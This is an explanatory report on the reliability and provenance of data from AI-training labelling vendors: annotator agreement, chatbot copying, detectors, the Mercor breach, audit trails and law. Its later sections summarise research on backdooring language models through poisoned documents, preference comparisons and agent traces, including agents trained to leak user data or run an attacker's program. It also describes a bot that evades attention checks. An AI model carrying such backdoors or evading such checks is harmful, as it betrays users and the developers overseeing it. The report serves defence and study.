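Working separately, the annotators agree on 20 + 65 = 85 emails, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Annotator A marks 30 per cent of the emails as spam and annotator B marks 25 per cent. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, the probability that both would choose "spam" is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the probability that both would choose "not spam" is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. On a widely used scale from 1977, this counts as "substantial" agreement, although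 the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

In the last column the annotators agree on every email. Chance agreement is 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58, so kappa is (1 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 1. If the chatbot mistook ten newsletters for spam, both annotators would have the same ten wrong labels, and kappa would still be 1. A customer who used kappa to choose between the two pairs would prefer the copied labels. The customer would also lose the first pair's 15 disagreements, which identify the emails a third person should check.

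In practice, labels that two annotators copied from a chatbot would often not match exactly, because chatbots vary their answers and annotators phrase their questions differently. The calculation assumes that the two annotators make their mistakes independently. Copying breaks this assumption, and so do faulty instructions, because two careful people who follow the same wrong rule will make the same errors.

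Measuring agreement is better at exposing people who do not read the tasks. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked for several AI companies says they either choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one. Random choices give a kappa near 0 against a careful annotator, and consistently choosing the worse of two answers gives a negative value. Agreement can be measured only on tasks that the vendor gives to more than one person.

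A customer who suspects copying can look for shared mistakes. The customer runs a sample of the emails through several popular chatbots, has trusted staff label the same sample, and picks out the emails that a chatbot got wrong. An annotator who made most of the same errors as a chatbot probably copied it, unless people tend to make those errors too. Matching the chatbot on easy emails doesn't show copying, because the annotator may have labeled them correctly without help.

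### How many annotators use a chatbot

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models dates from the first months after ChatGPT became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for 46 summaries of medical paper abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from model-written ones, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

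The sample was very small, and summarising a technical text is a task people are likely to give to a chatbot, so the figure does not apply to labelling in general. A follow-up by the same group and others later in 2023 found a similar rate, about 30 per cent, on a summarising task with no rule against language models. Asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

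No comparable measurement seems to exist for the vendors of 2026, but the practice has continued. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. Two said people had lost work for using AI, and one of the two said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in that report.

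These accounts show that vendors catch some offenders, but not how many they miss or whether the AI-written work was bad. The customer objects partly because it could have asked a chatbot itself for far less money. Copied preference labels are also a technical concern because they record another model's output, including its tendencies and errors, instead of what a person prefers.

### Detectors and recordings

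Scale's supervisors were told to rely on a detector in 2023 or 2024. But by 2026, an internal document that Cox obtained forbade reviewers on OpenAI projects to use GPTZero or any other detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. It also forbade them to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar.

Even modest error rates make a detector awkward to use. Suppose a chatbot wrote 200 of 1,000 answers, and a detector finds 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the human answers. It flags 180 answers correctly and 40 wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five is false. The false-positive rate can be much higher for people writing in a second language, as many annotators do. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors misclassified 61 per cent of them as machine-written.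 Those detectors are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Better detectors will not help with the simplest labels, because a detector needs a passage of text to analyse. The word "spam" or a click on answer B is the same whoever produced it.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look instead for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to tell suspected annotators which signs they noticed, since that would make the signs easier to hide. An annotator who knows the signs can still edit the text and wait a few minutes before submitting it.

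A vendor can also record the work as it happens. According to the noyb complaints, up to 19 trackers record Outlier workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale rejects the complaints, saying in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, and that workers consent to them. It says a separate tool, which records time and screen activity on certain projects, runs only after the worker opts in and starts it.

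A screen recording is direct evidence of how somebody produced a label, and it would reveal an annotator who pasted a finished answer into the form. But an annotator can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out, and the recording will show only ordinary typing. Someone also has to review the recordings, which would take about as long as the labeling itself if they watched every session at normal speed.

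Software can now imitate the typing as well. Westwood (2025, *PNAS*) built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys automatically. He gave it an invented person's age, education and other characteristics, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions with known answers meant to catch people who are not reading. Westwood also tried to expose the program with questions that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, and it answered as if it did not know.

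Westwood did not test his program on labelling work, and a labelling platform that checks identity documents and faces is harder to enter than a survey. But an account owner who had already passed those checks could run a similar program instead of hiring a worker in Kenya. Known-answer questions and keystroke records would then offer little protection.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Honest, qualified reviewers can still leave serious errors in a dataset. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks for evaluating language models. In each task, the model receives a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Vendors also sell graders of this kind for training.

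OpenAI created the set to try to remove faulty tasks from an earlier collection. In 2024 it hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each. They looked for vague descriptions and tests that would reject a correct solution, and OpenAI published the 500 tasks that passed. The files have stayed available in a fixed form since then, and users can check them against a hash.

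In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code when others would have worked equally well, and some checked for features that were not in the task description. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although nothing the model was given specified that name.

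OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so faulty tasks were bound to be concentrated in this group. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, which means at least about 16 per cent of the 500 are faulty. Models usually passed the other 362 tasks, so few of those probably have tests that are too strict, but the audit did not check them for tests that are too lenient and accept wrong solutions.

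The first review missed so many faults because the developers in 2024 had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject. By 2026 the engineers could examine what strong models had written and see where a correct solution had failed. A task with a grader can be rerun repeatedly in this way, which is an advantage over an ordinary label. Even so, the faults took about eighteen months to find in one of the most closely watched evaluation sets in the field, and far fewer people examine a privately purchased batch.

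SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that Scale AI published in 2025, has similar problems. OpenAI audited it in 2026 and found faults in about 30 per cent of its tasks. It is fairer to compare this figure with the minimum of 16 per cent for SWE-bench Verified as a whole than with the 59.4 per cent for part of it.

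## The breach at Mercor and why labelling vendors rarely supply provenance records

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write tasks and judge answers for AI developers. In March 2026 it installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, which let an intruder into its systems for several days. The intruder copied personal data about Mercor's workers and possibly information about its customers' projects. The public knows much less about whether anyone changed the labels Mercor was preparing for those customers, and finding out requires provenance records, which labelling vendors rarely supply.

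### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor confirmed the incident to TechCrunch on 31 March. According to Claim Depot's summary of that report, *Mercor Data Breach* (2026), a spokesperson called Mercor "one of thousands of companies" affected and declined to say whether anyone had accessed, taken or misused customer or contractor data. The day before, the extortion group Lapsus$ had offered Mercor's data for sale on Telegram.

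Mercor did not give a fuller account until 25 June, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors. The letter dates the intruder's access to 24 to 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. PyPI had removed the malicious package within hours on 24 March, so most of the intrusion took place after that. Mercor writes that it detected the activity quickly, but the access ended on the day Lapsus$ advertised the data, and the letter does not make clear which came first.

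The reported size of the theft depends on the thieves' own claims. Lapsus$ claimed as much as four terabytes according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), but hundreds of gigabytes according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' statements.

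These three items add up to slightly more than four terabytes, and none of them is a customer's dataset. Such datasets could still have been stolen, because a million short labelled text records would fit in about one gigabyte. In April Nolan described unconfirmed online reports that the thieves had obtained datasets used by Mercor's customers and details of those customers' secret projects.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. The Next Web cites a lawsuit that puts it at more than 40,000. In a public update on the day of the letter, Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach exposed sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8 per cent of five million.

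### Customers, lawsuits and later growth

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. According to The Next Web, customers were alarmed mainly by the possible loss of their methods, such as their criteria for selecting data and their rules for annotators. A competitor who obtained these could learn what a developer was trying to teach its models. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. The Next Web's summary also mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but the article reports that Anthropic had made no public comment, so that investigation remains unconfirmed.

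Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor as part of a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab.

Contractors began to sue on 1 April, and HR Dive found at least four cases in the federal court for Northern California that month. By 23 April there were at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Apart from the breach, they claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results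 with clients and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims, which it calls speculative, and says it complies with the law.

None of the reported claims concerns altered labels. The plaintiffs are workers and job applicants, who have no reason to know what Mercor delivered, and no customer appears to have sued.

The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's sales. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October.

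### Whether anyone altered the data

Mercor's letter and public update describe theft but do not mention alteration. In the update, Mercor also says that many customers were less affected because the work is done on their own platforms, and that it gave each customer the findings relevant to them. Customers may therefore know whether their labels were altered, but no public document states that anyone compared the labels with an earlier copy.

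The attackers seem unlikely to have altered the labels. An extortion group makes money by threatening to publish or sell the data it has copied, and quietly changing labels would have earned it nothing. A customer who trains a model on the data would still rather check the labels than rely on an argument about motive. Which check the customer needs depends on where its labels were during the intrusion.

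| Where the labels were | What would reveal a change |
|---|---|
| Delivered before 24 March and stored by the customer | A hash that the customer calculated on receipt |
| Finished before 24 March but still on Mercor's systems | A manifest from before that date, signed or stored elsewhere |
| In progress on Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March | A history of every entry and correction that the intruder could not rewrite |
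| Entered on the customer's own platform | The customer's own history, searched for activity by stolen accounts |

A customer in the first row hardly needs Mercor's help, because an intruder at the vendor cannot reach the customer's storage. In the second row, the manifest's usefulness depends on when Mercor calculated the hashes. If it did so in April, they would match the data even if the intruder had altered it.

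Integrity is hardest to check while labelling is in progress, because annotators and reviewers legitimately change labels all day and the dataset's hash changes with them. The customer needs to know who made each change and to trust that nobody has edited the history. Mercor could have combined the hashes of all entries in the history into one value, as Sigstore's log does, and sent that value to the customer every evening. If an intruder had then rewritten an old entry, the value recomputed from those entries would not have matched the one the customer had received. This would not have exposed a false label entered through a stolen account, but the history would have shown which account entered it and when.

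The theft could also affect labels made after it. If the claims about interview recordings and identity documents are right, buyers of the data could use this material to help open annotator accounts under other people's names.

### Records that exist but stay private

A vendor that publishes no provenance records may still keep them. If the plaintiffs in the lawsuits against Mercor are right about the monitoring and the screenshots, the company had detailed evidence of how people produced their labels and gave some of it to clients. Scale AI's Outlier platform, which tracks keystrokes and mouse movements, must also produce a large record that the public never sees.

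A few developers have published enough to show what such records contain. OpenAI's PRM800K, from 2023, is a set of about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Each submission includes a code for the annotator, the time, and whether it was a quality-control question. OpenAI also published the annotators' instructions. Nvidia identified Scale AI as the vendor for HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from 2024, and published the rating guidelines.

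A customer could use PRM800K's codes to find everything else a careless annotator had labelled. The G7's dataset elements would not let them do this. But the codes and times are ordinary fields in a file. No annotator or vendor signed them, and anyone who edits a copy can change them too.

Contract terms are even scarcer, and journalists revealed most of those that are public. In January 2023, for example, *Time* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the vendor Sama $12.50 an hour for work done in Kenya. No labelling vendor appears to publish standard terms that promise a signed history of each label.

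Many vendors therefore probably keep basic histories. They are less likely to sign them, to have a copy that they cannot change, or to use a format that another company's software can read. Large customers may have obtained some of these features privately, and neither they nor the vendors have much reason to announce it.

### Labels that nobody can rebuild

One explanation for the missing records is that a label can't be rebuilt from source. A user who suspects that a software package was tampered with can rebuild it and compare the hashes. But a lawyer who rates the same two answers again a month later may give a different rating, even if nobody tampered with the first.

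This means nobody can check a label by rebuilding it, but a vendor can still hash and sign it. This limit doesn't apply to everything vendors sell. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes vendors selling reinforcement learning environments, simulated programs in which a model practises a task and receives a score. A vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the criteria for a good slide. For programming tasks, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including the original bugs and the engineers' fixes.

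The PowerPoint copy is software, so the vendor could supply build provenance for it today. A purchased repository usually comes with a Git history that identifies every change by hash. There is little public sign that vendors advertise provenance for these products, which suggests that the lack of a source is not the main obstacle.

### Secrecy and privacy

Customers have good reason to hide their specifications, because a list of tasks and scoring rules shows what a developer thinks its model does badly. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, drawing on a New York Magazine report, says Mercor's recruits were not told whose model they were training.

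Vendors also have their own secrets to protect. A vendor's network of experts is a large part of what it sells, and a customer who knew the experts' names could hire them directly. A full record might also show that a vendor had sold similar work to a competitor. Vendors quarrelled publicly over this in December 2026. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, relays a Forbes report that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor for the same contracts, had criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients, put them at less than 1 per cent of revenue and rejected the charge that it was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without records of what went into each delivery, an outsider cannot test either side's account.

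Secrecy explains why vendors do not publish their records, but not why they would withhold them from the customer who wrote the specification. A vendor can also prove some things without revealing them. For example, it could sign a statement that annotators followed instructions identified by a particular hash, and disclose the instructions later if a dispute arose.

The hash of a single record can reveal its label. Anyone who has the email and the hash can try "spam" and "not spam" and see which one matches. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it and giving those values only to the customer.

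Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because detailed records of who labelled what also show how individual workers spent their day. The lawsuits against Mercor concern this sort of material. Keeping a screen recording for every label would give a vendor's customers better evidence, but it would also leave more for an intruder to steal. In the European Union, data-protection law still applies to records that use codes instead of names if the vendor can connect the codes to people.

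Identifying annotators by code reduces the harm from a breach and is enough for most purposes. PRM800K shows that a developer can publish the annotator's code with each judgement without naming anyone. The vendor keeps the list that connects codes to people in a separate system and opens it only for an investigation. An annotator who does not know the client can still approve a batch by its number.

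### Subcontractors and pay

When a vendor passes work to a subcontractor, the customer can only learn about the annotators from a company it has no contract with. The subcontractor may not want to reveal how it recruits, and the vendor may not want to reveal that it used a subcontractor.

Software supply chains are much longer, and provenance still works there when people use it. Each publisher can attest to its own package without knowing who will use it. A labelling subcontractor could likewise sign a statement about its part of a batch, and the vendor could include that statement in its own. A subcontractor could lie, but its signature would show who made the false claim.

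Pay may also discourage record-keeping. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per task loses money by stopping to take notes, and bonuses for speed, like those at Outlier, increase the loss. But the contract with Sama set an hourly rate, Futurism mentions hourly pay at Mercor, and neither arrangement is known to have produced signed records. Annotation software can also record the time, the account and the version of the instructions automatically.

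### Certificates, registries and demand

Buyers often ask a vendor for a security certificate or an audit report instead of provenance records. A common one in the United States is the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, such as who can log in and how the company responds to an intrusion. A vendor could pass the audit even if half its labels were wrong, because the auditor does not look at them.

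Certificates do not guarantee secure systems either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action against Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve. Delve is a startup that helps companies obtain compliance certificates, and Claim Depot reports that LiteLLM replaced it with a competitor after the attack. The court has not ruled on whether any of the three defendants was negligent.

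SOC 2 also has an optional category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An auditor could use it to test whether a labelling platform records every correction, but not whether each label is right. Few buyers seem to require it.

Another explanation is that labelled data has no equivalent of PyPI, where publishers can put attestations and installers can look for them. But a vendor and a customer who deal directly do not need a registry. They can exchange public keys when they sign the contract, and the vendor can send a signed manifest with each batch.

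The remaining possibility is that buyers do not ask for provenance records, which fits the evidence better than the other explanations. Signing a manifest takes little work and reveals nothing new to the customer, so a few large buyers could probably get signed manifests by making them a condition of payment. About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop foundation models, according to 茄子, so its customers have plenty of bargaining power. Most of them kept buying after the breach, and Mercor's list of improvements covers password changes, network controls and monitoring but does not mention signed deliveries.

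Some of these customers may not ask for provenance records because the annotators work on the customer's own platform, which keeps a history of every label. These customers still have to trust the vendor about who is using each account. Smaller customers receive finished files and have neither such a platform nor much influence over the vendor.

### Audit trails in clinical trials

Drug companies have kept histories of human-made records for decades because regulators require it. In the United States, the main rule is Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations, which dates from 1997. It applies to electronic records that the FDA's other rules require, including much of the data from clinical trials.

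Part 11 requires an audit trail that automatically records every entry, change and deletion, with the time of each. A correction must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspectors read and copy it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship or approval. The company must verify people's identities before it lets them sign.

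Trials of cancer drugs contain records that closely resemble labels. A radiologist looks at a scan, measures the tumours and decides whether the disease has progressed. In many trials two radiologists read each scan separately, without knowing which treatment the patient received, and a third settles disagreements. Suppose one of them measures a tumour on the wrong image and corrects the mistake a few minutes later. The trail might contain the following:

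| | First entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 mm | 27 mm |
| Person | Reader 2 | Reader 2 |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | 3 March, 10:31 |
| Reason | None needed | Measured on the wrong image |

When a radiologist takes a measurement for a drug trial, nobody can rebuild it from source, and a second radiologist might well choose a different number. The work often passes through a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for the drug's developer, and the patient appears only under a code. The trial therefore has most of the features that supposedly prevent labelling vendors from keeping records. Trial records exist anyway because the FDA can reject a trial whose data it does not trust.

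The comparison is limited because a drug trial may have a few thousand patients and trained staff at known hospitals, while a labelling project can have many thousands of contractors who work from home. Part 11 also does not require signatures to be cryptographic. In a system the company controls, a username and password can be enough, so an inspector must trust that the system kept its administrators from altering the trail. A signed manifest held by the customer would require less trust.

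An audit trail also cannot show that a measurement is right. A doctor who invents a patient and enters the data on plausible dates leaves an orderly trail, so companies also send staff to compare the entries with hospital records. Software writes the trail automatically, but this comparison takes trained people's time, and regulators now encourage companies to focus it on the most important data.

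Label histories would cost very little to store. At 500 bytes per entry, the histories of a million labels would take up half a gigabyte. The expense would be people's time. Contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, and its gross margin, the share left after direct costs, was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If record-keeping added 5 per cent to contractors' paid hours, it would cost about 3.3 per cent of revenue, or a tenth of the gross profit. A vendor could absorb that or raise its prices slightly.

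### What the law requires

No comparable rule covers training data in general. The laws most often cited differ in whether they cover labels from a vendor and in how much detail they require.

| Law | Does it reach vendor-supplied labels? | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Software components, at least the direct dependencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, in data for high-risk systems | Labelling procedures for a dataset |
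| EU AI Act, public summary | Yes, as part of the training content | General description of private datasets |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes, in data for generative AI | Types of labels, and whether the developer bought the data |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer of a digital product to draw up an SBOM in a machine-readable format. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027. The manufacturer keeps the SBOM with its technical documentation and must give it to the authorities on request, but does not have to publish it. The Act defines components as hardware or software, and software as computer code, so a table of labels is not a component. A grader written as a test program is code, but it normally stays with the developer after training and does not become part of the product.

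Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating labelling. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and requires suitable practices for the data used to train, validate and test them. These practices must cover the data's origin and preparation, including annotation and labelling. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". After a delay adopted in 2026, these duties apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery.

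The duty falls on the developer of the system, who must describe the labelling procedures in its technical documentation. Authorities can also demand access to the datasets. But the Act does not require a history, a hash or a signature for each label, so an inspector could obtain a dataset and still be unable to tell who labelled it. A separate provision requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply certain tools, services and components for it. This might give developers a legal reason to demand information from labelling vendors, although the text does not mention them. Most of Mercor's revenue comes from developers of general-purpose models, so much of its work would fall outside Article 10 unless somebody used the same data for a high-risk system.

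The AI Act places a different duty on developers of general-purpose models, who must publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The template requires only a general description of private datasets obtained from third parties if those datasets are not publicly known. Developers do not have to state who produced the labels or what instructions the labellers were given.

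Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. For labelled datasets, it must also describe the types of labels, but a phrase such as "preference rankings and written demonstrations" could probably meet this requirement. The law does not make clear whether developers must name each vendor as a source, and it does not require them to disclose the number of annotators, their qualifications or the share of labels that a second person checked.

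## Poisoned data that passes integrity checks

A malicious record that is already in a batch when the vendor signs it will pass every later hash and signature check, like a false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. The customer's risk then depends on how many bad records an attacker needs and how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The intended misbehaviour was producing gibberish. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

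The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which was 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

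The result applies to a very simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which an attacker could use to disrupt a service but not for much else. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

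Labelling vendors mostly supply data for fine-tuning, so another of their experiments is more relevant here. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. They note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less thoroughly than that of poisoning web pages.

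Not every kind of poisoning attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a subtler attack varied with the percentage of poisoned examples in the data, not their number. They recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and on trained models.

### Poisoned human preferences

The earlier experiments that most closely resemble an attack by a dishonest annotator poisoned preference comparisons. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used to train a reward model, creating a backdoor that made the language model comply with harmful requests. A year later Fu and colleagues published a set of tests for such attacks and also found them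 feasible.

Souly and colleagues point out that neither group examined how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that work from this period often reported only the poisoned share. Customers of labelling vendors therefore can't tell from this work whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of bad comparisons or a fixed share. One annotator might supply a fixed number alone, however large the project, but an attacker would need many accomplices or accounts to supply a fixed share of millions of comparisons.

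### Poisoned recordings of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools or websites. Developers train agents partly on traces, step-by-step recordings of what an agent saw and did, which they may buy from outside suppliers. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested what happens if an attacker poses as such a supplier.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 traces from a simulated online shop and varied the number of poisoned traces. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent confidential user information to the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

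| Poisoned traces | Share of the clean traces | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |

The threshold was higher in a web-browsing test with about 45,000 examples, where 225 poisoned examples were the fewest to have any effect and the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 454. In both tests, the poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a customer who measured only task performance would have had no reason to suspect the supplier.

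Boisvert and colleagues also ran the data through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. The table gives the models' results on the shop traces.

| Guardrail model | Poisoned traces flagged | Clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% | 51.8% |

All four flagged clean traces more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reacted mainly to addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in a shop's records. Agents also send data to servers in normal use, so a reader has to know what the user asked for to recognise a malicious transfer.

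An honest supplier can also provide poisoned data. In a further experiment, the researchers put hidden instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that an agent encountered while it was recording traces. The agent followed some of these instructions, and models trained on its recordings learned the same behaviour. With 200 poisoned traces in the shop test, the newly trained agent obeyed the hidden instructions every time, compared with 17 per cent of the time before training. The supplier could collect such traces without knowing they were poisoned, describe the process truthfully and sign the file. The provenance record would help an investigator only if it also listed the websites and tools that the recording agent had used.

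### Pretraining poison that survives later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, showed that some backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the chatbot training. An attack that merely disrupted the model's output persisted even when 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned.

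In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues) extended this to agents that can run commands on a computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. All later training, on examples to imitate, preference comparisons and automatically scored practice tasks, used clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program from the attacker.

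The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7 per cent of requests, the middle one on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, although an attacker who can reach many users also gets many attempts. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. They also did as well on standard tests as models trained without poisoned data.

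These results required far more poison than the gibberish experiment. At 0.1 per cent, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 2,500, or 0.0005 per cent, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. That run used a different trigger, which reached only 20 per cent in a comparable run with the full amount of poison. The 1.4 per cent is also a rough figure because it comes from the only model trained at the lower level. It suggests that a small amount of poison can still have some effect after extensive clean training, but 250 documents may be too few for a reliable backdoor of this more dangerous kind.

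### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

In all these experiments, an expert who looked at the right record with enough context could in principle spot the problem. With subliminal learning, even that may be impossible. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often started to name the owl as its favourite animal.

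Cloud and colleagues concluded that the transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same pretrained model, called the base model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Related experiments with ordinary text produced stronger transfer between models, but later researchers attributed this to faint signs of the trait that human readers and other models can often find in the text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, and reports that the effect is particularly strong when the models share a base model and can also transmit harmful behaviour.

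Researchers disagree about how easily this would happen in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model instead of changing all its weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they questioned the student model using background instructions different from those used in training.

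Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. They also found almost no transfer from about 26,000 number lists with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The student named the cat, its teacher's favourite, only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the smallest LoRA addition. But the effect grew with more data, and full fine-tuning needed far more lists than a small LoRA addition. They conclude that the effect depends on how tightly training restricts changes to the model, and that LoRA is only one way to restrict them. This account seems better supported because it explains the earlier negative result and they reproduced the pattern with other restrictions. It is also compatible with the finding that the effect depends on background instructions.

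Preference data can also carry a hidden trait without anyone writing a new record. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers selected comparisons from an existing dataset, and a model trained on the selection acquired a bias that no individual comparison expressed. If a vendor sold such a selection, every comparison in it could be genuine and match its hash in the original dataset. The customer would have to ask how the vendor chose the records and which model, if any, it used to do so.

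### The chance that reviewers miss everything

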